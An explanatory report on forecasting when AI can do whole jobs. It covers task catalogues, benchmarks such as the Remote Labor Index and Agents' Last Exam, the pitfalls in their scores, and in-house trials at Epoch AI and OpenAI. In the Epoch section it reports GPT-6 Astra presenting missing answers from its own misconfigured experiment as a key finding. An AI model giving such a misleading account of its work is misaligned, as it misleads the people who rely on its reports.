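# Forecasting when AI will handle the full range and the rare cases of human work

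## What is being forecast

Forecasts about AI and work estimate when AI systems will be able to do the work people are now paid to do, and when employers will routinely use them for it. Most current systems run on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text and can write, calculate, answer questions and produce computer code. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers. Scores have risen quickly, and a simple way to forecast a date, though it may be misleading, is to extend the trend until it reaches the level of a competent worker.

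A curve of scores shows how fast AI is improving, because it compares each system with the one before on the same problems. A date taken from that curve doesn't tell an employer when AI will do what the staff do. That requires comparing AI with a person across the whole job, including tasks nobody thought to put in a test. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, gives an example in its essay *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). By early 2026 the best models had matched industry experts on GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from realistic job tasks, yet the effects on the economy were still muted. The test may have left out the hard parts of the work, since a benchmark needs well-defined, self-contained tasks that someone can mark quickly. Or employers may just have been slow to adopt AI, and the score alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

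### Tasks, jobs and agents

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as matching an invoice to an order. A job is the set of tasks that one person does for an employer, and an occupation is a group of similar jobs. According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a job may include dozens or hundreds of tasks, depending on how finely the work is divided.

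The tasks that make up a job can change while its title stays the same. Secretaries used to answer phones, take shorthand, file papers and type. Clerical workers today still type but do little of the rest, and many of them handle expense accounts and plan events. Even if AI masters today's tasks by the forecast year, the job may consist of different ones by then. Staff at Epoch AI prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If AI becomes better at that, the hard part becomes asking good follow-up questions during the interview. The essay concludes that arguments of the form "job X is just doing Y" give dates that are too early. This is a fair warning, although the essay includes no measurement of how far the hard part can keep shifting.

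An AI model on its own turns an input into an output. An agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal by using software tools. It might open a file, search the web or run a program, then look at the result and choose the next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds "with little to no human oversight" to its definition. For forecasting, it is better to leave that part out, because the amount of oversight is one of the things to be forecast. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold. The same model can fail a task in one scaffold and pass in another, so some reports that AI cannot do a task reflect the limits of the scaffold. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) expects significant gains in usefulness from fairly simple scaffold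 improvements.

Breadth is the share of the different tasks in human work that an AI system can do to the standard expected of a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged" because they excel at some tasks and fail at others that people find no harder. A rare case, or edge case, is a situation that seldom occurs in a job and that the usual procedure does not cover. Rare cases occur within tasks, so a system can have high breadth and still mishandle the rare cases in every task it covers.

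It also matters how easily someone can verify the result. Writing software that must pass a set of tests is a checkable task, because anyone can quickly find out whether the software works. In a judgement task, only an experienced person can assess the result, or its quality becomes clear only later. The Epoch AI author asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The article was readable but had many small faults of fact and style, most of which no automatic test would have caught. There were so many that the author preferred to start from scratch.

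Some judgement rests on knowledge that the expert cannot put into words. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) includes in this category both situations without precedent and situations where people have plenty of experience but cannot state it as a rule, as when a nurse recognises distress in a patient who has said nothing. Rare cases often, but not always, call for this kind of judgement. An invoice in an unfamiliar currency may be rare, but a clerk can check it against the exchange rate in a minute.

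Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds over repeated attempts and changed conditions, rather than whether it can succeed at all. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into four properties, and a highly capable system can be poor on all of them. Consistency means that repeating a task gives the same outcome. Robustness means that the system still works when an instruction is reworded or a data field is renamed. Predictability means that the system can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety means that its failures do limited damage.

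### How O*NET divides up work, and what it leaves out

Many estimates of how much work AI could do start from O*NET, a public catalogue sponsored by the US Department of Labor that has detailed data on 923 occupations. Its smallest unit of work is the task statement, which describes one duty in one occupation. The current release has 18,838 task statements, or about twenty per occupation, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*. The catalogue groups them into more than 2,000 detailed work activities, then into 325 intermediate and 41 general ones, so analysts can compare similar duties in different occupations. Each statement can have ratings for importance, relevance and frequency, according to O*NET's *Task Ratings*.

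The entry for bookkeepers, O*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, has 28 lines. One reads "Match order forms with invoices, and record the necessary information." An invoice that agrees with its order to the penny belongs under that line. So does one from a supplier that has changed its name and is billing for half a delivery. The frequency scale in O*NET's *Task Categories* has seven steps, from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more", and it applies to the line as a whole. There is nowhere to record that one invoice in twenty is strange, or what the clerk does about it. (Another line covers reporting discrepancies in records, but it has no division into common and odd ones either.)

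Short task descriptions make it hard to judge whether AI can do the work. In July 2022, the OECD asked twelve computer scientists whether AI could carry out thirteen tasks from vocational exams. According to the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, most of the tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings than those with long ones. One task was to create a 3D computer model of an object, but the description didn't say what the object was. The short descriptions may have hidden the difficulty, or those tasks may have been easier; thirteen tasks are too few to tell which. The ratings predate ChatGPT and are only of historical interest, but the problem with the descriptions remains. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026), which also relies on O*NET task descriptions, warns that two workers in the same role may picture different situations when they read the same description.

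Turning a one-line task description into a test narrows the task further. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) compares written prompts for a language model with the O*NET tasks they are meant to represent. Its instructions for this step call for an estimate of the percentage of the full task that a prompt covers, counting the task's physical work, dealings with people and information gathering. They explicitly allow answers as low as 0 to 10%. If a prompt covers only 10% of a task, an AI could complete it perfectly and leave 90% of the task undone.

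*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a list of tasks misses the "connective tissue" between them, meaning the order of the work, the relationships and the knowledge nobody wrote down. The paper examines the most widely cited estimates built on O*NET, which Eloundou and colleagues produced in 2023. Those estimates count a task as "exposed" if a language-model tool would at least halve the time it takes with no loss of quality. Eloundou and colleagues had said themselves that their analysis would largely fail if jobs do not really break down into tasks.

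Some evidence supports this worry. Lund and colleagues cite a replication in which three newer models applied the 2023 scoring rules and produced average exposures that differed 3.6-fold. Their scores differed most for supervisors and for occupations that mix mental with physical work. This doesn't prove that the missing tissue is the cause, but it makes any single percentage of "work AI can do" hard to take at face value.

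In September 2026 O*NET's *What's New?* announced an expansion of the catalogue's measures of working conditions from 57 to 81, including new measures of remote work, digital collaboration and workload. The additions will describe the setting of a job better, but they won't count its rare cases.

### Four milestones

Much disagreement about dates comes from people forecasting different events under the same words. At least four need separating.

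| Milestone | What would show it | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do a task once | One acceptable result, perhaps the best of several tries | Success on the next try |
| AI does the task reliably | Acceptable results over many attempts and under changed conditions | The other tasks in the job |
| AI can fill a whole job | The full bundle over months, rare cases included, with no more supervision than a person would get | An employer who wants it, at a price that pays |
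| AI is in routine use | Ordinary, continuing use in production | Reliability, or most of the job |

AI can come into routine use before it is reliable, as in the last row, provided somebody checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that AI coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

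The long-running dispute over "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, shows how unclear the milestones are. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the start of 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met that definition or came close. Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra's newsletter about the future of AI, disagreed and called for clearer milestones. The definition allows both views because it does not specify whether systems must outperform humans consistently or only at their best, or whether "most" refers to the number of tasks, the hours they take or the wages they earn.

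In a later post, Cotra estimated that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the time until their median forecast. That is the date by which they think powerful AI is as likely as not to have arrived. Her yardstick in Planned Obsolescence is to imagine removing every person from a sector and ask how far output would fall. She calls it "adequacy" when output would no longer fall to zero, "parity" when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise without the people, as in chess. Tractors have been in routine use for generations, but farming has not reached even adequacy, because every tractor would stand idle without people. Forecasting that AI will work alongside people in every industry is therefore a much weaker claim than forecasting that it will run those industries, and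 the two dates could be far apart.

None of the four milestones is a forecast of job losses. In 2017 Frey and Osborne put the probability of computerisation at 97% or more for accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation. According to the National Academies, US employment in those services grew by 19% over the next seven years. Software may have been able to do the tasks despite this growth, so the number of people employed is a poor guide to what machines can do.

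### Three readings of "routine"

Forecasters must choose a measure of "routine use" before they can predict it. One is the share of firms that use AI in producing their goods or services. Surveys can measure this fairly easily, but a firm where one clerk drafts a weekly letter with AI counts as much as a firm that sends every invoice through an AI agent. Another is the share of an occupation's hours that AI takes over, counted as the hours people would otherwise have worked. The most demanding measure is the share of output that goes out without a person checking each item, though someone may still check samples.

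The share of firms using AI, the share of working hours it takes over, and the share of its output that is used unchecked can reach the same level years apart. Suppose half of all firms with bookkeepers use AI, the firms are of equal size, and the AI takes over 5% of the bookkeeping hours in each firm that uses it. By the count of firms, AI has reached 50%. By hours it has reached 2.5%, and even if that figure doubled every year, it would not pass half until the fifth year. The share of unchecked output might still be zero then, if every firm requires a signature for each payment. Unchecked use can also come before widespread adoption. A customer-service chatbot sends its replies straight to the customer, so a company can have thousands of unchecked answers a day in an industry where few other firms use AI. A forecast of "routine use by 2030" can therefore be right by one measure and badly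 wrong by another.

### A thousand invoices

An invented example shows the effect of rare cases. A company receives 1,000 invoices, of which 950 are ordinary and 50 are exceptional. Its AI handles 99% of the ordinary ones and 40% of the exceptional ones correctly. On average, it would therefore handle 940.5 ordinary invoices and 20 exceptional ones correctly, or 960.5 of the 1,000.

| | Invoices | Accuracy | Right | Wrong |
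|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 950 | 99% | 940.5 | 9.5 |
| Exceptional | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | about 96% | 960.5 | 39.5 |

About three quarters of the errors (30 of 39.5) come from the one invoice in twenty that is unusual, so an overall accuracy of 96% makes the system seem closer to finished than it is. A developer who tested only on ordinary invoices would report 99% accuracy, and raising that to 100% would not remove any of those 30 errors.

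If nobody can tell which invoices the AI got wrong, the company has to check all 1,000 to catch every mistake, including the 960 or so that were fine. The company then counts as a user of AI, but its share of unchecked output is zero. If someone can pick out the 50 exceptional invoices beforehand, a clerk can handle those and the other 950 can go through unchecked, with an error rate of 1%. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what a wrong payment costs. The unchecked share rises from zero to 95%, even though the AI is equally accurate in both cases.

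The error rate depends on how well the exceptional invoices are sorted from the routine ones, which is hard because some exceptions look ordinary. An invoice in a foreign currency is easy to spot, but a duplicate with a new number is not. If the sorting catches only half of the exceptional invoices, and the AI does no worse on the missed ones than it usually does on exceptions, 975 invoices go through unchecked and 24.5 of them are wrong. That error rate of 2.5% is two and a half times what the company thought it was accepting.

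## Tests against professionally finished projects

A floor plan or a product video has no single right answer to check against, so the most direct way to test AI on such work is to give it a project that a professional has already finished and ask people to compare the two results. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) does this with 240 freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing AI, released the index in October 2025. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best rate was 2.5% at release and 41.3% in November 2026.

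Few other results show such a large improvement on work that someone once paid for. The implications for jobs depend on which projects are in the test, who judged the AI's work and how much help it had.

### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They removed categories that involve physical labour, teamwork or conversations with the client. They also removed work that nobody can assess immediately, such as raising a website's position in search results, and work that judges couldn't view in a web browser. That left 43 categories.

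The researchers advertised in each of the 43 categories and recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours. They bought samples of the freelancers' past work for an average of $41 each. After adding a few dozen projects from elsewhere and discarding unsuitable ones, they had 240 projects in 23 categories. Most produce visual or audio work, such as 3D models, animations, floor plans, games and music. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project, although half the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The average price was $633 and the median $200. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes one of the longest public examples, in which the client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, all made from photographs. It took the freelancer 60 hours.

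Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. This makes the test harder for AI than the freelance market. They also left out teamwork and conversations with clients, which probably makes the test easier. An automation rate of 41% therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of freelance work, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

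The agent gets the client's brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the judges can open. It is instructed to produce what the brief asks for without asking any questions. The freelancer who did the original job supplied the brief and the files, so that the package would contain everything the job needs, which real clients do not always provide.

Three trained judges then compare the AI's work with the freelancer's, each taking at most about 20 minutes. They grade the AI's version as one a reasonable client would reject, one the client would accept, or one the client would accept and that is better than the freelancer's. The majority decides. The judges forgive small flaws in the AI's version if the freelancer's has similar ones. The researchers first tried detailed checklists for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

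The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two judges who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. It is more reassuring that the researchers re-examined every project the judges had passed, and that two of them reviewed a random sample of 50 projects without finding a wrong rejection.

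Many of the early failures were obvious. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent sent an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect judging to take longer, and judges to disagree more, as obvious failures disappear.

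### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The scores below come from Mazeika and colleagues, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Working conditions | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | Usually one hour, at most $30 per project | Trained judges, with the researchers rechecking every pass |
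| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | Anthropic's Cowork scaffold | Trained judges for the leaderboard |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Up to 24 hours and $150 per project, with a second agent as critic | Human judges at Scale Labs |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | "High" effort setting | Not named beside the score |

In July, *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported a slightly higher score for Fable 5, 16.1%. According to The Decoder, the evaluators had evaluated only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Passing 35 of those 218 would give 16.1%. Passing 38 of all 240 would give the Center for AI Safety's 15.8%, so that figure probably includes the other 22 projects, three of which passed.

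With 240 projects, each pass adds about 0.4 percentage points. The rise from 2.5% to 4.2% was four projects and could easily be luck. Going from 15.8% to 41.3% took about 61 more projects, far too many to be luck.

Some of the improvement before November may have come from giving agents more time, better tools and a way to review their work. In October 2025, agents often had one hour for jobs that took people more than a day, and little of the relevant software was installed. The average attempt cost $2.34 and none reached the $30 limit, so money was not the constraint. By July 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours on a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor if the job needed one. A second agent opened the results, took screenshots and criticised them as a demanding client might, and the first agent then revised its work. The Center for AI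 Safety found that this process improved the results.

The July results don't include a rerun of an older model under the new conditions, so the size of this effect is unknown. The scores of OpenAI's models suggest it was modest. GPT-5.2 scored 2.5% under older conditions and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% under the new ones, so the newer model and better conditions together added 3.8 points. Under the same July conditions, Fable 5 scored 15.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 instead of $50, but mainly because it costs more for the same amount of text. Most of its lead probably came from the model itself, although a stronger model may also make better use of 24 hours and a critic.

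The November jump was even larger. In the same table, Anthropic gives 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so Fable 5.2 scored roughly twice as high as the next-best model. Extra effort doesn't explain the gap, because Fable 5.2 ran at "high" while the other models ran at their highest effort setting. Anthropic doesn't list the scaffold, budget or judges beside the scores, and refers readers to the model's system card, a technical report, for its methods.

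A score based on the number of projects passed is also a poor measure of their value. In October 2025, Manus passed six projects with a combined price of $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total for all the projects. That share was about half its automation rate because the jobs it could do were mostly small.

### Why people still do the judging

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace it. The judge opens and inspects both versions of a project, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted its strictness until its results on four earlier models matched the human judges' combined rate of 3.3%. Then they had it evaluate the work of two newer models.

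| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost as people did but made the new ones look two to three times as good as they were. For example, one client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been rendered from was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at its geometry to notice this. AI agents are still weak at operating such programs, so an AI judge tends to miss these faults in an AI's work.

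Extending a trend in scores from an AI judge with a fixed standard can be misleading. As models learn to make work that looks finished, the scores can rise quickly even if clients would still reject most of the results. The Center for AI Safety also published three examples of Fable 5's work from July and judged that a client would have accepted none of them. The model's engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude.

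An AI that fails most projects can still save a client money, depending on what the failures cost. Mazeika and colleagues track this with a measure called "autoflation". For each project they take the freelancer's price or the cost of the cheapest successful AI attempt, whichever is lower, and compare the total with what the freelancers charged:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lower costs ÷ sum of the freelancers' prices)

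This formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if the client knew in advance which projects the AI could do. A client who doesn't know has to pay for every attempt. Suppose each attempt costs the full $150 that Fable 5 was allowed in July, and the AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects. At a success rate of 15.8%, the client saves an average of $100 in freelancers' fees per project, for a net loss of $50. At 41.3%, the client saves $261, for a net gain of $111 before paying anyone to check the work. Trying AI first can therefore become worthwhile well before AI does most projects acceptably.

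### Two tests of office work

RLI leans heavily towards design and multimedia, and AI does better in tests with more writing and research. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, and each task takes a professional about seven hours on average. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a customer. Other experts compare the AI's version with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

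APEX-Agents, from the recruitment company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. They take professionals about two hours. The agent works in a set of folders that also contains duplicates, half-finished projects and documents about other clients, so it has to find the relevant material first. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts. Using an AI judge is easier to defend here than for a 3D model, because about 90% of the answers are text and the facts are fairly objective.

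According to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, the best scores in February 2026 were 74% on GDPval, 30% on APEX-Agents and 4% on RLI. The GDPval score includes ties; GPT-5.2 Pro beat the expert in 60% of comparisons and tied in 14%. All three tests are meant to measure valuable professional work, but their scores differ so much that converting one of them into a share of the economy gives an answer that depends mostly on the choice of test.

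The type of output probably explains more of the differences than the length of the tasks does. GDPval mostly calls for documents and spreadsheets, which models handle far better than video and 3D design. Within RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that projects that took people longer were no harder for AI.

GDPval also supplies all the information the agent needs, apart from what it can find on the web. About 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One calls for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a newer model can look up what happened. By contrast, the creators of APEX-Agents used language models to make its tasks harder, which may make them less typical of the work. The February scores on both tests predate several generations of models, so they are too old to show what AI could do at the end of 2026.

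### Two very different scores on Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to combine real projects with automatic marking in Agents' Last Exam, a test with about 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. Many of the tasks come from projects that took experts days or weeks. Engineers turn each project into a program that sets up a virtual computer, gives the agent its instructions and marks the result against a hidden reference. The program often checks first for a fatal error, such as a cutting tool that would crash into the workpiece. An agent that makes such an error gets zero for the task, while one that avoids it can earn partial credit for accuracy.

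The marking produces a full pass rate, which is the share of tasks that earn full credit, and a mean score, which averages all the marks, including partial credit. Confusing the two can make an agent seem much more or less capable than it is.

In June 2026, Sun and colleagues reported an average full pass rate below 1% on the hardest tier. In September, OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. By November, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* page listed two more figures for the same model.

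| Result | Model | Tasks | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1% (June) | Average over many agents | The 38 hardest public tasks | Full pass rate |
| 24.0% (June) | GPT-5.5, the best at the time | All 152 public tasks | Full pass rate |
| 59.3% (September) | GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Not stated, probably mean score |
| 42.6% (November) | GPT-6 Astra | 122 public tasks in version 1.1 | Full pass rate |
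| 73.1% (November) | GPT-6 Astra | 122 public tasks in version 1.1 | Mean score |

OpenAI did not say which tasks or measure it used, but the 59.3% is most likely a mean score, because its scores for two older models are much closer to those models' mean scores than to the share of tasks they fully passed. OpenAI gave 53.6% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a mean score of 48.4% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard and fully passed 30.3% of the tasks. It gave 48.7% to Fable 5, which in June had a mean score of around 40% across the three tiers and had fully passed 22.0% of the public tasks. OpenAI's scores still differ from these means, so it probably used different tasks or settings from the leaderboard's.

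The apparent leap from under 1% to 59% in three months therefore comes from comparing full passes on the 38 hardest tasks with what is probably partial credit on a broader set. Real progress was slower but still fast. The best full pass rate on the public tasks was 24.0% in June and 45.9% in November, when Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led, although the two versions of the test don't contain the same tasks. Snorkel AI doesn't give separate results for the hardest tier, where no agent had passed more than one task in June.

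GPT-6 Astra's November figures, a full pass on 42.6% of the tasks and an average score of 73.1% over all of them, imply an average of about 53% on the tasks it didn't pass. The value of half-finished work varies. A colleague can add a missing table to a report in an hour, but a circuit board with one missing connection may not work at all, and someone has to find the fault.

Sun and colleagues also classified the failures of one agent, Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, and relatively few from carrying out a good plan badly. The agent often wrote a quick script where a professional would have used the field's specialised software. It lacked knowledge of how people in that field work, so better computer skills alone would not fix this.

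### Work that hardly any test covers

Even together, the four tests cover a small part of human work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford (2026) compared 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, with all 1,016 occupations in O*NET. They had GPT-5 match a sample of about 10,000 tasks to O*NET's fields of work and to the skills each task requires. On 90 examples checked by hand, the human and AI classifications agreed about 90% of the time.

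Most of the tasks turned out to involve programming and mathematics, a field that employs 7.6% of American workers. Much other work also happens on computers but is nearly absent from the tests:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

The benchmarks' coverage of skills is just as lopsided. Most of it goes to getting information and working with computers, which by the researchers' estimate account for less than 5% of employment. The benchmarks largely leave out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since researchers prefer checkable tasks that are easy to describe in writing.

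Together, the 43 benchmarks covered 85% of the skill categories, though a single example was enough to count a category as covered. GDPval had the broadest coverage. RLI's was much lower, partly because the study could use only nine of its public projects.

Agents' Last Exam, which is too new to be in the study, was designed to close such gaps. It has at least one task in each of its 55 fields, but of the 122 tasks in version 1.1, only two are legal, two concern education and information, and one belongs to the social sciences. Its reviewers also reject any task without a measurable result. One of their examples of an unsuitable task is "Design an RPG game with monsters", because nobody can mark it objectively. Reproducing an existing game is acceptable because a program can compare the copy with the original, but this leaves out the designer's job of deciding what would make a good game.

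Management and law lack tests, so AI may be better at them than anyone has measured. But trends in the tested fields are weak evidence for forecasting progress in the untested ones, since work goes untested largely because it is hard to mark. Developers also train models on problems that a program can mark, so AI may well improve fastest in the fields with the most tests.

### What a high score would show

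Brand and Burnham argue that even a score close to 100% on RLI next year would not mean AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent receives one complete set of instructions, works alone and hands in one set of results, whereas employees have to find out what the client really wants, ask for missing information, respond to comments and follow the company's policies. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to change jobs much as coding agents changed programming, with people spending less time producing the work and more time planning it, handing it to AI and checking the results.

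The people who built these tests claim more for them. Sun and colleagues hold that an agent that passes their exam in a field is ready for sustained professional work in it. Mazeika and colleagues concede that an AI with a perfect RLI score might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they excluded. But they say an AI that could do all current remote work, and had not merely been trained for the test, would probably have skills general enough to learn new jobs as they appear.

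Brand and Burnham's objection is weaker for freelancers. An animator hired for one advertisement works from a brief and a folder of files, and may know nothing else about the client's business. A score near 100% would threaten much of that animator's income, even though somebody would still have to agree on the brief. The objection holds for salaried jobs, and there is already evidence for it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2, on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

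The automation rate also shows less about reliability than its name suggests, because the judges assess only one submission per project. The 240 projects are unrelated, so they can't show how an AI handles the rare cases within one job. Testing that would require the AI to do the same kind of work many times with different complications. Parts of Agents' Last Exam come closer to such a test. One of its manufacturing tasks has 18 versions, each with a different workpiece to machine, and the same program marks them all.

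## Measurements on work that organisations assign

Some organisations have begun to measure AI on the tasks their own staff do. These tasks keep many of the vague instructions and house rules that tests leave out, because nobody has turned them into self-contained projects. However, the organisation usually chooses the tasks, sets the standard and publishes the result, and outsiders can rarely repeat the measurement. Most of the evidence also comes from AI companies and research groups, whose staff probably use AI better than most workers do.

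### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

Anson Ho, the Epoch AI researcher who asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a newsletter article, also tested AI on other parts of his job. It failed every task, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version of this trial, the Epoch Automation Reports, with 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), each of six models had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

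Epoch AI scores the work against a rubric that lists the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that AI could take over the task. In October 2026 the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

Hong and colleagues would have rejected each result or sent it back for revision, so the 65% figure does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work or is 65% of the way to doing it. The requirements also differ in difficulty. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

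A single mistake can make a report worse than no report, even if the report meets most of a rubric's requirements. In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can process or produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who trusted the write-up would have been misled, and would have found the mistake only by checking the experiment's settings.

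In the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's style but still crammed too much information into its chart. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clear.

Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and the institute now partly automates this step in its daily work. This is good evidence of progress, since an employer changed how it works. But removing tasks that AI can do also lowers the average score. If the chart task had stayed in with a score of 100%, and all tasks counted equally, the average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. More importantly, the number of tasks AI could take over would have been one of twelve instead of none of eleven. If Epoch AI keeps removing such tasks, the average could stay level for years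 while AI takes over more of the work.

All the models that Hong tested in November also fell short of the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 had just more than doubled Fable 5.1's score on the Remote Labor Index, but this large gain on freelance projects was not enough to meet the standard for this office's work. However, a pass mark doesn't show how much closer the new models came.

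Epoch AI doesn't sell AI models, so it has less reason than a developer to want high scores. Its staff may judge strictly whether a machine can do their jobs. The larger weakness is that 11 tasks at one research institute, each attempted once, provide little evidence about other employers or reliability.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI has far more data, because its researchers use coding agents all day and the company can analyse the sessions. It published its first detailed account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, in September 2026. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* followed on November 18.

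For the September analysis, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge from the sessions whether the agent had succeeded at what the researcher asked. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need and calculated a success rate for each group, leaving out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also recorded whether a person had to step in, which happened in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

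For November, OpenAI updated the method and reported how often agents succeeded without any human intervention. The results appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates also differed by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models and serve them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in the TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported the second figure as a 75% failure rate, which is too strong a claim because the 75% can include tasks that an agent completed after a researcher stepped in.

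This difference between types of work makes the trend hard to interpret. If researchers gave agents only those two types of task, and monitoring rose from none of the tasks to 39% of them, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% even if the agents never improved. That is almost the same as the real increase for two-to-four-hour tasks. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could also have hidden some progress, because the company reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would lower the success rate if the agents stayed the same. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

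Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also distort the success rate. If agents succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, fail at 47 and have uncertain outcomes on 13, the published rate is 46%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 53%. The uncertain outcomes are probably more common on judgement tasks, because a classifier can't settle them by looking for a passed test. If so, the published rate describes checkable tasks better than it describes research as a whole.

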